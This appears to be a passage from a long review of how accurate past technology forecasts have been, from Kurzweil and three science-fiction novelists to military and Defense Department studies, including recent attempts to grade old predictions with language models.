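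This diagnosis is plausible, but Luu made it after he knew who had been right, and he had chosen the successful forecasters for their success. He also offered a counterexample. Steve Ballmer, who later ran Microsoft, knew the industry well and had information as good as Gates's, but he still expected too little change. He said the iPhone had "no chance" of winning a significant share of the market.

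### How Kurzweil scored both 86% and 7%

More people have graded Kurzweil's predictions than those of anyone else on Luu's list, and their grades differ widely. Kurzweil himself gave the highest, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), which reviews the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a year or a few years. Together these make 127, or 86%. He called 17 of the rest partially correct and three wrong.

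Stuart Armstrong organised a more independent test, reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, at 30% and 57% respectively. Luu objected that Armstrong's own group had supplied only 506 ratings, about three per statement, and that people had chosen which statements to rate.

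Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He argued that even a score of 30% was far better than chance, because the predictions were specific. Carl, a commenter, pointed out that a forecaster can raise the score by adding obvious predictions. A forecaster can also repeat one prediction in different forms, such as faster chips in laptops and then in supercomputers.

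In 2020 Armstrong repeated the test with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings to 105 statements. About 24% of the ratings were true or weakly true, and half were plainly false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality, which they rated false. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Luu warned against reading these percentages as the share of predictions that came true, since they are shares of all the ratings. When he averaged the ratings for each statement, only three of the 105 came out closest to "true". "True" was the most common rating for 14 statements.

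Some of the gap between 86% and 7% arises because Kurzweil and Luu graded different lists. Kurzweil graded 147 predictions, all for 2009. Luu graded a Wikipedia list that included many of the bolder predictions for 2019. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited that list in support of the 86% figure. Armstrong's volunteers provide a fairer comparison with Kurzweil's own count, because they graded predictions for the same year from the same book. Their figures of 42% and 30% suggest that friendly grading roughly doubled or nearly tripled his score.

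A forecaster's score depends heavily on how the grader divides up the text. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that in January 2010 Kurzweil found 108 predictions for 2009 in the book and claimed credit for 102. By October he had found 147, and Armstrong later found 172. If a sentence makes four claims and three come true, a grader who splits it up will award 75%, while one who keeps it whole will award nothing. Luu kept sentences whole, so he marked wrong the prediction that people would use computers the size of "rings, pins, credit cards and books" because only the book-sized ones had arrived. Kurzweil also gave himself points for predicting that things would not happen, including one for saying that a satisfactory virtual sense of touch would not yet be available and another for saying that the lack of it would keep virtual sex out of the mainstream.

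Kurzweil and Luu also interpreted the same predictions differently. Kurzweil had written that cables were disappearing. He marked this correct because wireless devices were spreading, but Luu marked it wrong because cables were still everywhere. To show that computers were commonly embedded in clothing, Kurzweil cited music players worn on the sleeve and a range of clothes with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He gave himself partial credit for predicting that most text would be dictated, citing phone apps released at the end of 2009, though he admitted that most text was not dictated.

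Such generous readings can make a bold prediction true, but they often leave little in it that was new. IEEE Spectrum's John Rennie saw this problem in two of Kurzweil's predictions. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he meant only that people would carry small digital devices, that had already happened, and many of his listeners probably had one in their pockets. In 1990 he made a celebrated prediction of a society that lived online, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Luu likewise found that Kurzweil's few correct predictions tended to be dull, such as that there would be no global economic collapse.

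*more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a post by another futurist, calls Kurzweil's count "essentially sound". Like Kurzweil, this futurist had given himself high marks. He judged 66% of his own group's 1990s forecasts for 2025 correct and a further 22% essentially correct.

### Predictions that come true late

Kurzweil had a serious argument for counting near misses as correct. In 2002 he bet the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which means passing for a human in conversation. Kurzweil later made a film in which a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the money in that case, but Kurzweil asked whose vision of the future would have been correct. He said Kapor was implying that it would take centuries, if it ever happened, rather than four extra years.

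This is fair if the question is whether Kurzweil foresaw a strange development, but it is much less useful to anyone who had to act on the date. A company founded in 1999 to sell products that relied on driverless cars would have run out of money long before the cars arrived.

Six of the predictions Luu marked wrong describe things people can use in late 2026. Phones can translate conversations between people who share no language, caption speech for deaf people, and read printed text aloud to blind people. They can also answer a call and ask why the person is calling. Shops sell glasses with displays in the lenses, and computer programs produce pictures, music and fiction. If all six now count as hits, Kurzweil's score on Luu's list rises from 4 to 10 out of 59, or 17%.

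Self-driving cars are harder to grade. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Kurzweil expected driverless cars in the first decade of the century, but he described them following sensors in the road and driving mostly on highways. Today's driverless cars rely mainly on their own sensors, and the taxi companies started on city streets. Ignoring these differences in both of his predictions for that decade would bring the score to 12 out of 59, or 20%.

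Kurzweil's score has therefore roughly tripled with time, though four-fifths of the predictions still fail. For example, people are still allowed to drive on highways, computer chips are not made of carbon nanotubes, and few homes have a reliable robot. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that Kurzweil had expected too much of hardware and biology but had done much better on software. The commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted the speech and translation programs of 2020 by extending the methods then in use. If that is right, some of the predictions that came true late are better evidence of foresight than most of those that came true on time.

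Some predictions on the 1967 list have also come true late. Kay mocked its prediction of effective appetite and weight control, which drugs such as semaglutide now provide. He also counted battery-powered transport among the failures, but carmakers now sell millions of electric cars a year. Both came into wide use about twenty years after the deadline.

A grader can't wait forever, though, because with unlimited time only impossible predictions fail. One solution is to check whether the delays follow a pattern. Kurzweil's predictions might come true about ten years late, or they might take twice as long as he expected. In either case, his 1999 predictions about 2009 would come true around 2019. His predictions about 2019 would come true around 2029 under the first pattern and 2039 under the second, so graders will eventually be able to tell the two apart.

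Neither theory would justify a prediction whose date keeps moving. In 2001 Kurzweil expected life expectancy to be rising by more than a year every year by 2011, and in 2016 he expected this by 2029. His date had moved back 18 years in 15 years, so he put the event further away in 2016 than he had in 2001.

### Winning by betting against change

If forecasters promise too much, someone should be able to do well by betting against them, and the economist Bryan Caplan has. According to Luu, Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets by 2022. He mostly waits for someone to make a wild claim, turns it into a precise bet and takes the cautious side.

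Caplan chose bets that he was likely to win, so his 23 straight wins are much less surprising than 23 straight wins on coin tosses, which would have a chance of about one in eight million. Someone with a 97% chance of winning each bet has about an even chance of winning 23 in a row (0.97²³ ≈ 0.50), and someone with a 90% chance would do it about one time in eleven. Caplan's record therefore shows that he is good at spotting foolish claims, and that people make enough of them for him to keep finding bets.

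A forecaster can win a bet against change without foreseeing what the future will be like. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020. Britain left on January 31, 2020, so he won by a month. Before the deadline, the British had voted to leave, two prime ministers had resigned over it, and the argument had dominated the country's politics for years.

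Luu made the same criticism more generally, arguing that Caplan's method will never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. Caplan's hit rate is perfect, but his coverage of new developments is close to zero. Someone who bet in 1990 against every specific advance that futurists promised for 2010 would have won nearly every time but would not have predicted the web.

### False promises and missed surprises

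The futurists' failed predictions don't prove that the future changed less than they expected, because changes they never mentioned may have replaced the ones they promised. In 1983, O'Neill named six industries in which America had to compete or lose its economic lead: microengineering, robotics, genetic engineering, magnetic flight, family aircraft and space science. Family aircraft never became a common way to commute, and he left out software, the industry that did most to keep America ahead.

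Dixon predicted both too much change and too little in a single chapter. He expected perfect speech recognition by 2005 and the end of income tax by 2020. But he thought digital cameras would not match film until 2020, and they matched it many years earlier. He expected thousands of amateurs to broadcast over the internet from their bedrooms to audiences of a few dozen or a few hundred. Millions of people now do this, and some reach more viewers than television channels do.

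Low hit rates give readers good reason to doubt a famous futurist who promises a specific advance by a specific date. To show that less change arrived overall, someone would have to add up all the changes that came, including those nobody promised, and compare the total with what forecasters had led people to expect. Kay's productivity figures are a rough attempt at this for economic output, but nobody has done it for how strange the future turned out to be.

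## The view that the record is fair but hard to read

Some of the people who have spent the most time with old forecasts find that a respectable share came true, but that it is very hard to say how good that share is. *Futurism's Track Record* leaned this way in 2014. It reported the impression that futurists who respected known physics had usually been right about what would become feasible, but had often expected it too soon. Eight years later, Karnofsky commissioned a count of how many forecasts had come true.

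### Grading three novelists

Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had not been chosen for their accuracy. He remembered that people speak of a "Big Three" of science fiction, looked up who they were, and chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein after quickly checking that they had made the right kind of predictions. Arb then spent about eight weeks on the study and worked with contractors to score the predictions.

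A prediction earned two points if it was unambiguously right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was unambiguously wrong. Most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb generally gave these the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Futurists usually predict things too early, and this therefore probably lowered these three authors' scores less than it lowered Kurzweil's, since his predictions specified years.

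Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5. A prediction scored 1 if it was already generally known, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but on trend, 4 if it was above the trend or oddly detailed, and 5 if it was prescient with no trend to go on. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* later reused both scales to grade a scenario about AI. The table gives Karnofsky's counts for predictions at least 30 years ahead, where "hard" means a difficulty of 4 or 5.

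| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without the ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Asimov, hard | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Clarke, hard | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |
| Heinlein, hard | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% |

Arb's own report gives higher figures than Karnofsky's for what it calls strict accuracy, at 57% for Asimov, 48% for Clarke and 36% for Heinlein. Karnofsky left out the few predictions with shorter horizons, and Arb kept correcting verdicts after publication, so the two sets of figures need not match. Asimov's figures differ by 13 points, but he made so few predictions that changing seven verdicts from wrong to right would produce that gap.

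Arb also calculated the ratio of impressive to embarrassing predictions, which was 1.9 to 1 for Asimov, 0.8 to 1 for Clarke and 1 to 1 for Heinlein. Heinlein ranks ahead of Clarke on this measure but far behind him on hard predictions. Leech (2022), writing for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

### Hits on the hard predictions

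The top level of Arb's difficulty scale is the closest measure in the literature of how well forecasters foresaw strange developments. But Karnofsky's tables combine it with the level below, which includes predictions that were merely "oddly detailed". So a very exact forecast about an ordinary machine can count as hard, just as a forecast of something nobody had thought of can.

A worse problem is that the definition of the top score, 5, uses the word "prescient." A prediction can only be prescient if it comes true, so a grader who took the word literally would never give a 5 to a failed prediction. But the scale was meant to measure how far a prediction departed from conventional wisdom when its author made it, not whether it came true.

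That may help explain why Asimov and Clarke did better on hard predictions than on easy ones, when hard predictions should fail more often. Asimov was right on 48% of his hard predictions and 42% of those rated 1 to 3, while Clarke was right on 58% and 45%. Hindsight could produce this pattern if graders judged detailed predictions that had come true to be harder than similar ones that had failed. Chance could also produce it, since Asimov's 10 out of 21 on the hard predictions is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere between about 28% and 68%.

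Heinlein shows the opposite pattern. He was right on 42% of the easier predictions, the same as Asimov, but on only 1 of 17 hard ones. Almost all of the difference between the three men therefore comes from the hard predictions. Together they made 62 hard predictions with a clear verdict, and 25 of these (40%) came true, compared with 45% of the easier ones. If the difficulty ratings are roughly sound, these writers were nearly as reliable when they predicted departures from the trend as when they followed it. That would be remarkable, but careless difficulty ratings would produce the same result.

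Only 25 predictions met Karnofsky's strictest criteria, which required a hard prediction about technology with a definite date. Asimov had five right, one wrong and four ambiguous. Clarke had six right, five wrong and two ambiguous, and Heinlein had none right, one wrong and one ambiguous. Asimov's score in this group is 83%, but it is based on only six predictions and falls to 50% if his ambiguous cases count as failures.

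The individual predictions are more informative than these percentages. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to see the person they had called, study documents and photographs, and read passages from books. Karnofsky thought this prediction would have been impressive even in 2004. Ordinary telephones had no screen in 1964, but Bell was already showing a video telephone at the New York World's Fair that year, so Asimov mainly foresaw that people would read on one.

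Asimov's other celebrated correct prediction from that year was that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, with a manned expedition "in the works". Clarke predicted in 1950 that unmanned machines carrying television equipment would make the first surveys of the planets from orbit. These forecasts were good because they were restrained. Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's correct predictions said, roughly, that progress wouldn't be too exciting. A forecaster can therefore score well on hard predictions partly by being good at seeing that the future will be less strange than other enthusiasts expect.

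In 1964 Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, and do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. This is one of his best claims to have foreseen something strange. Arb first rated the prediction as hard, but later lowered its difficulty rating to 3, which no longer counts as hard. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought it more impressive than any of Clarke's correct predictions that were still rated 4.

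The failed forecasts were bold in a different way. Asimov expected even ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983, and in 1960 he imagined factories using fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. Heinlein correctly predicted that there would be no time travel. He also predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have conquered it, so one of those predictions had to be right and the other wrong.

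While grading, Leech would often smirk at a claim and then realise that it had come true under a different name. He thought that developments pass from ludicrous to commonplace all the time without anyone remarking on it. If so, a grader in 2022 would tend to rate some strange predictions as easy, and the hard category would lack some of the hits that matter most here.

### Why Karnofsky called the record fine

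Karnofsky was answering skeptics of his claims about AI, who had suggested that people are so bad at predicting the distant future that they should ignore such claims even when they can't find a flaw in them. To answer this, he needed to show only that futurists weren't hopeless. He thought the off-the-cuff guesses of three novelists were enough, with about half of Asimov's non-obvious predictions coming true. He admitted that he had no numerical benchmark for "fine" and that other people might read the same predictions differently.

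Karnofsky also distinguished inaccuracy from overconfidence, which critics tend to conflate. A 2002 study judged about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for the year 2000 accurate. Muehlhauser, Karnofsky's colleague, interpreted the pair as claiming 90% to 95% confidence and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agreed, and thought that sounding so sure had spoiled their performance, but he considered getting 40% to 50% of interesting predictions right normal and useful. For that reason, he had not asked Arb to record how confident the novelists were.

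He expected current forecasts about AI to be better than the novelists', because researchers had surveyed hundreds of experts, spent thousands of hours on reports and trained themselves in calibration. But he thought that forecasts only as good as the novelists' should still be taken seriously, even by someone who couldn't tell whether they resembled Asimov's or Heinlein's. For example, someone who thought the forecasts equally likely to match Asimov's 48% accuracy on hard predictions or Heinlein's 6% would give them a 27% chance of being right. A 27% chance that this is the most important century in history would justify a great deal of attention.

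A hit rate describes a collection of predictions, though, and any one of them may be much more or less likely to come true. A reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that his claims about this century, which include human minds running on computers and AI that does science much faster than people, are far wilder than any of the novelists' examples. Asimov's record with phones and Mars probes is weak evidence about claims that wild. It does count against the argument Karnofsky was mainly trying to rebut, that nobody can say anything useful about the world fifty years ahead.

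Other readers doubted that the three novelists were a fair sample. Science fiction writers may become classics partly because their futures age well, while those whose futures come to look silly drop out of print. Choosing the Big Three would then indirectly select people who had been right. Asimov had also written a huge amount about science and often discussed the future on television, so he was not typical of thoughtful people. Grading the non-fiction of forgotten writers from the same period could test this objection.

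People also disagreed about whether effort improves forecasts, and nobody had data to settle it. One critic expected serious reports to do somewhat worse than the novelists, because people who write for institutions try to look respectable, for example by opening with an official definition or relying on an official review. The reply was that the novelists had their own strong incentive to be entertaining.

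### Luu's objections and the disputed verdicts

Luu, whose own scores for futurists were mostly 10% or lower, accused Karnofsky of rounding up. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which Luu counted as misses. Arb's totals combine near misses with ambiguous cases. If all of these count as failures, Clarke falls from 47% to 40% and Heinlein from 32% to 28%. Luu granted that the three novelists would still have scored well above the futurists he had graded.

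His more damaging complaint was that some of the predictions Arb had marked as unambiguously right did not predict anything. One was a string of questions about computers in professional sport, such as whether the public would lose interest in betting if results became more predictable. Another was that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Others only extended an existing trend a little, for example that pollution would become more apparent.

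Predictions too vague to be wrong raise a forecaster's score, because they can still look right. If a third of Clarke's 129 hits were this vague, dropping them would lower his hit rate from 47% to 37%. Arb itself warned that the predictions were usually very vague, and that almost none said a given technology would reach a given level by a given year. Luu therefore thought it was a mistake to use the predictions' hit rate to support precise modern forecasts.

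His stricter rule has a drawback too. He refused to grade anything a forecaster said "may" happen, and he also criticised futurists for being too certain. One reader found this combination irritating but decided on reflection that the two points were mostly separate. They are connected in one respect, because a grader who discards every hedged statement keeps only the confident ones, which makes the forecasters look surer of themselves than they were.

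Arb offered critics five dollars for each spreadsheet cell they persuaded it to change, so some of these arguments took place in public. Heinlein had predicted that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb marked this right, apparently because of autopilots and an air force command post. A reader objected that Heinlein plainly meant central control by computer. Arb changed the verdict to ambiguous, though the reader still thought the prediction was a complete miss.

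Arb and the reader never agreed about Heinlein's 1949 remark that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery. Arb took this to mean cheap travel for ordinary customers, which has not happened. The reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready once somebody paid the large bill. They also argued over Heinlein's claim that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb could support its reading of that claim with the surrounding passage, in which a couple discuss an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon.

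Not all the corrections lowered the scores. When a reader asked why Asimov had predicted permanent cities in space within ten years of 1990, Arb checked the book, found no date more precise than the year 3000, and removed an apparent failure from Asimov's record. Such changes matter little among Clarke's 325 predictions, but in the strictest group, which has only 25, changing a couple of verdicts can turn a good record into a mediocre one.

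Luu was also unconvinced by the extra care behind recent AI forecasts. One report that Karnofsky relied on used the amount of computing that transformative AI might need to estimate when it would arrive. By Luu's account, the report's probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranged from 34% if computing got no cheaper to 88% if computing cost nothing, and someone without deep expertise in chips had guessed how far prices would fall. A defender replied that physics and ordinary extrapolation limit the guess, and that changing it by a factor of ten million moved the probability only from 34% to 78%. The exchange doesn't show whether careful long-range forecasts come true more often than casual ones, because it was too early to check the careful forecasts they were arguing about.

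### Why past exercises teach so little

Muehlhauser had already tried to learn from the record more systematically and had largely given up. He looked for studies that graded large collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and found only a few. He then paid the researchers behind one of the more transparent studies to do a new one on long-range forecasts, with a plan they registered in advance. He found those results hard to learn from too, and in 2019 he gave seven reasons why.

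The most basic problem is vague wording. Gordon and Helmer's experts expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. They expected general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which might mean one universal vaccine or the wide use of several ordinary ones. They also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would qualify.

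Precise forecasts can also be impossible to check, because the data are missing. One forecast from 1967 was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. The graders found two sources, but their figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over. Another forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available figures were for other years.

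Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, or they used words like "possibly" and "likely" that different readers take to mean very different probabilities, so their calibration can't be measured. Few studies offer a baseline either. Two further studies that Karnofsky mentions reported accuracy of 76% and 37%, but nobody can say which group of forecasters did better without knowing how hard the questions were.

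Muehlhauser thought forecasters usually had weak incentives to be accurate. As far as he could tell, neither the people who produced the most famous long-range studies nor their funders ever went back to check them. Forecasters seldom competed on the same questions, and some scoring rules did not reward them for giving their real probabilities. A low hit rate might therefore show only that forecasters weren't trying very hard to be right, and better incentives might produce better forecasts.

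Even a clear difference in accuracy between two methods would be hard to explain, because hardly any study assigned methods to forecasters at random. If engineers forecast more accurately than journalists, the cause might be their knowledge, their choice of questions or the kind of person who becomes an engineer.

Muehlhauser's last worry was whether old exercises resemble the forecasts people need now. Tetlock's study of political experts avoids most of the other problems, but its 2005 results mostly covered forecasts of five years or less. Its questions were also carefully written, with past frequencies to draw on. The staff of Muehlhauser's grant-making organization wrote their own questions quickly, many without clear past frequencies and some about events that had never happened before. He suspected the staff would do worse for these reasons, but they also had advantages, including calibration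 training and knowledge of Tetlock's results.

Vague wording makes it especially hard to judge whether forecasters foresaw strangeness. Muehlhauser gave six examples of forecasts precise enough to grade, and five of them put a number on something people already measured: world population, car fuel efficiency, carbon dioxide in the air, women's employment in Germany, and installed power in the European Economic Community. Three of his five vague examples described something new: the central data store, general immunization, and the high-IQ machines. He chose the examples as illustrations, so the proportions prove nothing, but there is good reason to expect the pattern. A forecaster can be exact about a quantity that already has a name and a unit, but has to improvise when describing something that doesn't exist yet. A grader who keeps only the precise forecasts will therefore discard many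 attempts to foresee strange developments.

Muehlhauser and Karnofsky worked for the same organization and knew much of the same evidence, and their conclusions are compatible. Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate long-range forecasts are and which methods improve them, but he couldn't learn this from the old studies. He responded by continuing to make long-range forecasts with stated probabilities, so that there would eventually be a better record to study. Karnofsky was asking whether forecasters were clueless, and it takes much less evidence to rule that out.

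### Language models as graders

We can get more evidence by waiting decades or by grading far more of the old material. Spicer (January 2025) announced in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* that he hoped to automate most of Arb's steps. He described his trial in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*.

Spicer gave language models an article that Asimov had written for the Toronto Star and asked them to extract every prediction related to technology. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings chosen to make its output as repeatable as possible. The reasoning model o1 was more consistent, finding between 12 and 17. In the run Spicer reported, the model produced 15 predictions, which covered 10 of the 14 that Arb had found. Sometimes several of the model's predictions matched a single one of Arb's. Two of the four it missed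 were about fertility, which it may not have counted as technology. It may have merged the other two, a space station and a return to the Moon, with other predictions about space.

The model then scored the predictions on Arb's scale from 0 to 2, and gave the same score as Arb to 7 of the 10. It therefore reproduced both the prediction and the score for half of Arb's original 14. But the model had generally scored more harshly than Arb, and Spicer adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the scores closer. The agreement is partly a result of those adjustments, and it covers only one short article by one author. A better test would settle the instructions first and then use texts by other people.

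This kind of automation would save less labour than it seems to. Spicer reports that Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts, and he did not try to automate the collection. He also left out the difficulty ratings, which he expected to be trickier.

Later in 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a much larger grading, described in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025). He was reading ten-year-old threads on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and judging the comments' foresight himself when he thought a language model might do it better. According to *HN Time Capsule* (2025), he had GPT-5.1 grade the commenters in 930 threads from December 2015, using a browser to look up what had happened since. This cost about 60 dollars.

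This means the cost of grading is no longer an obstacle, and a ten-year gap is just long enough to count as long-range. But the comments were ordinary conversation, and most commenters had not set out to forecast anything. The top person in *Hall of Fame*, which ranks commenters by average grade, averaged an A-minus over 25 grades. The model gave this person top marks for stressing a security technique that browsers later relied on, and for saying that the programming language Go needed a feature called generics. These were sound judgements about debates already under way. They are evidence of expertise, but little evidence about whether anyone on the site foresaw something that other programmers would have thought absurd.

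A language model's training data also includes how things turned out, so its judgments are exposed to hindsight bias, as those of Arb's scorers were. Better models will extract predictions more consistently and check facts more thoroughly, but neither improvement will show what seemed obvious in 1964. A model trained only on texts written before a forecast might do better. Researchers could use it to estimate how likely each prediction looked at the time, without giving it the outcome, and treat those estimates as the baseline that the old forecasts lack.

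## Whether steady trends are easier to foresee than new kinds of technology

If Clarke was right, forecasters should do well when they extend a measured trend and badly when a new kind of technology is coming. Kay and Luu would expect many trend forecasts to fail too, because they thought futurists had extended trends that were about to end. Arb's scores don't fit either expectation well, because Asimov and Clarke did at least as well on their hard predictions as on their easier ones. Other researchers have graded hundreds of predictions by other people, but sorted them by field or method, not by how new the predicted thing was.

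### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, graded the list with a panel of judges. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities each rated every item from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 a prediction that was just wrong, and a 5 one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking.

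Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the items passed. The test was strict, since an item failed if seven judges rated it 2 and the eighth rated it 3, for an average of 2.125.

| Four best-rated items | Four worst-rated items |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for digging, mining and generating power |
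| Direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many different uses for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

Albright found that about 80% of the items on computers and communication were accurate, while no other field did much better than 50%. John Kay had also singled out electronics when he read the list. Albright thought the forecasts in this field were more accurate because computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper, as anyone could see in 1967. Falling costs also let more people experiment with the equipment, which helped keep the trend going. He advised forecasters to look for other trends of this kind.

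Yet the four best-rated items describe what people would do with computers, satellites and lasers, all of which existed in 1967, and none forecasts a measured quantity. Albright's result therefore suggests that a steady trend in the underlying equipment makes new uses easier to foresee. If so, a forecaster can use trends to predict new developments.

One weakness of this explanation is that Albright already knew which trends had lasted. In 1967, passenger travel speeds had been rising for longer than computing power had, and they were about to stop rising. A forecaster who followed Albright's advice at the time would have extended both trends. Novelty also doesn't explain why all four of the worst items failed, since only the two about hibernation clearly describe something new. American engineers had already dug a huge crater with a nuclear explosion, and both superpowers were working on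 missile defence.

Muehlhauser bases his charge that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident on a remark in their book. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation on their list of 100 was very likely, and that they themselves "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser considered a gentler reading, that they gave most of the items perhaps a 65% to 90% chance, but rejected it because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list had a chance of more than 83%, at least 83 of the 100 should have come true, but only about 45 did.

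In computing and communication, though, the forecasters' 80% accuracy was close to what they had claimed. They were overconfident mostly about other subjects. They failed to see which of their subjects were predictable, and put hibernation on the same "very likely" list as business computers.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti give a much higher score. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they told readers at the NATO Defense College that forecasts of military technologies are accurate "76% or better" of the time. They reached this figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), when Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director.

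The researchers collected predictions about 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. After dropping statements too vague to judge, they had 81. They also removed caveats. When a forecaster wrote that a weapon was possible if research went well, the researchers graded the claim that it would exist.

Ten senior army scientists then judged the statements in their own fields, with at least four judging each statement. They could give partial credit, but mostly chose 0 or 1. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing judgment rather than an average, and gave special weight to the judges who knew most about the subject.

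A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically advanced country had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale, or begun using one, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require that an army adopt the system, because adoption depends on wars and politics as well as on technology, but this makes it much easier for a statement to count as true.

The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about information, which covered sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical technology, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large. The difference matches Albright's finding, although the judges, authors and subject were not the same.

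Part of the difference came from contradictions between the authors. The weakest category, weapons fired at visible targets, scored only 0.50 on nine statements. One author said that no ground vehicle or aircraft would have laser weapons, while two others predicted aircraft with lasers able to destroy other aircraft. The authors also disagreed about electromagnetic guns. At most one statement in each of these pairs could be right, so the category could have scored at most seven out of nine, or 78%.

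The words "or better" refer to two more generous counts. Kott and Perconti found that 81% of the statements were at least half true, and that 89% pointed to areas where research had advanced and still received funding. An idea could pass the second test after thirty years of funding without producing a working weapon. A stricter count from the same data, which requires a statement to be more than half true, gives 59 out of 81, or 73%.

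The forecasts described what equipment would be able to do and put no numbers on it (Kott, 2019, *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*), so they were not trend forecasts. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. The forecasts' high score therefore counts against the idea that forecasters can only extend trends.

How much the forecasts' accuracy counts as evidence of foresight depends on how new the equipment was. Kott and Perconti note that a major American weapon often takes about two decades to get from concept to first use, and that the basic science can take another ten years. Someone writing in 1996 about 2020 could therefore learn a lot from what laboratories were already working on. The grading rule also set no earliest date, so a prediction could count as correct even if the technology already existed when the prediction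 was made. One prediction was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks had been firing missiles guided by laser beams since the 1980s.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives reasons to expect a lower score. It argues that people in the US military tend to expect too much of new technology because of a "can-do" culture, competition between the services, and programme managers who oversell their projects to get money. The five authors may have escaped these pressures, or the judges, who all worked for the army, may have shared the optimism and been too easily satisfied. Outside judges could check this by grading the same 81 statements.

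### Why the totals run from 14% to 76%

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found much lower accuracy. They graded about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as a success if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, which is three years either way for a ten-year forecast. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy paper about whether people can usefully influence the far future, quotes their conclusion that long-term forecasts had "a worse success rate than a random guess".

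They also recorded nine features of each forecast. According to New Space Economy, these included the technology's maturity, but only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast made a statistically significant difference. If new technologies were much harder to forecast than established ones, maturity should have mattered, but with only about 300 forecasts, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. They found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

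*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), the study that Muehlhauser commissioned, used the same timing rule. Mullins took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, the RAND study and several United Nations reports. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead, and many were about population, energy or the economy. Mullins could check 435 of them, and 152 (35%) had succeeded.

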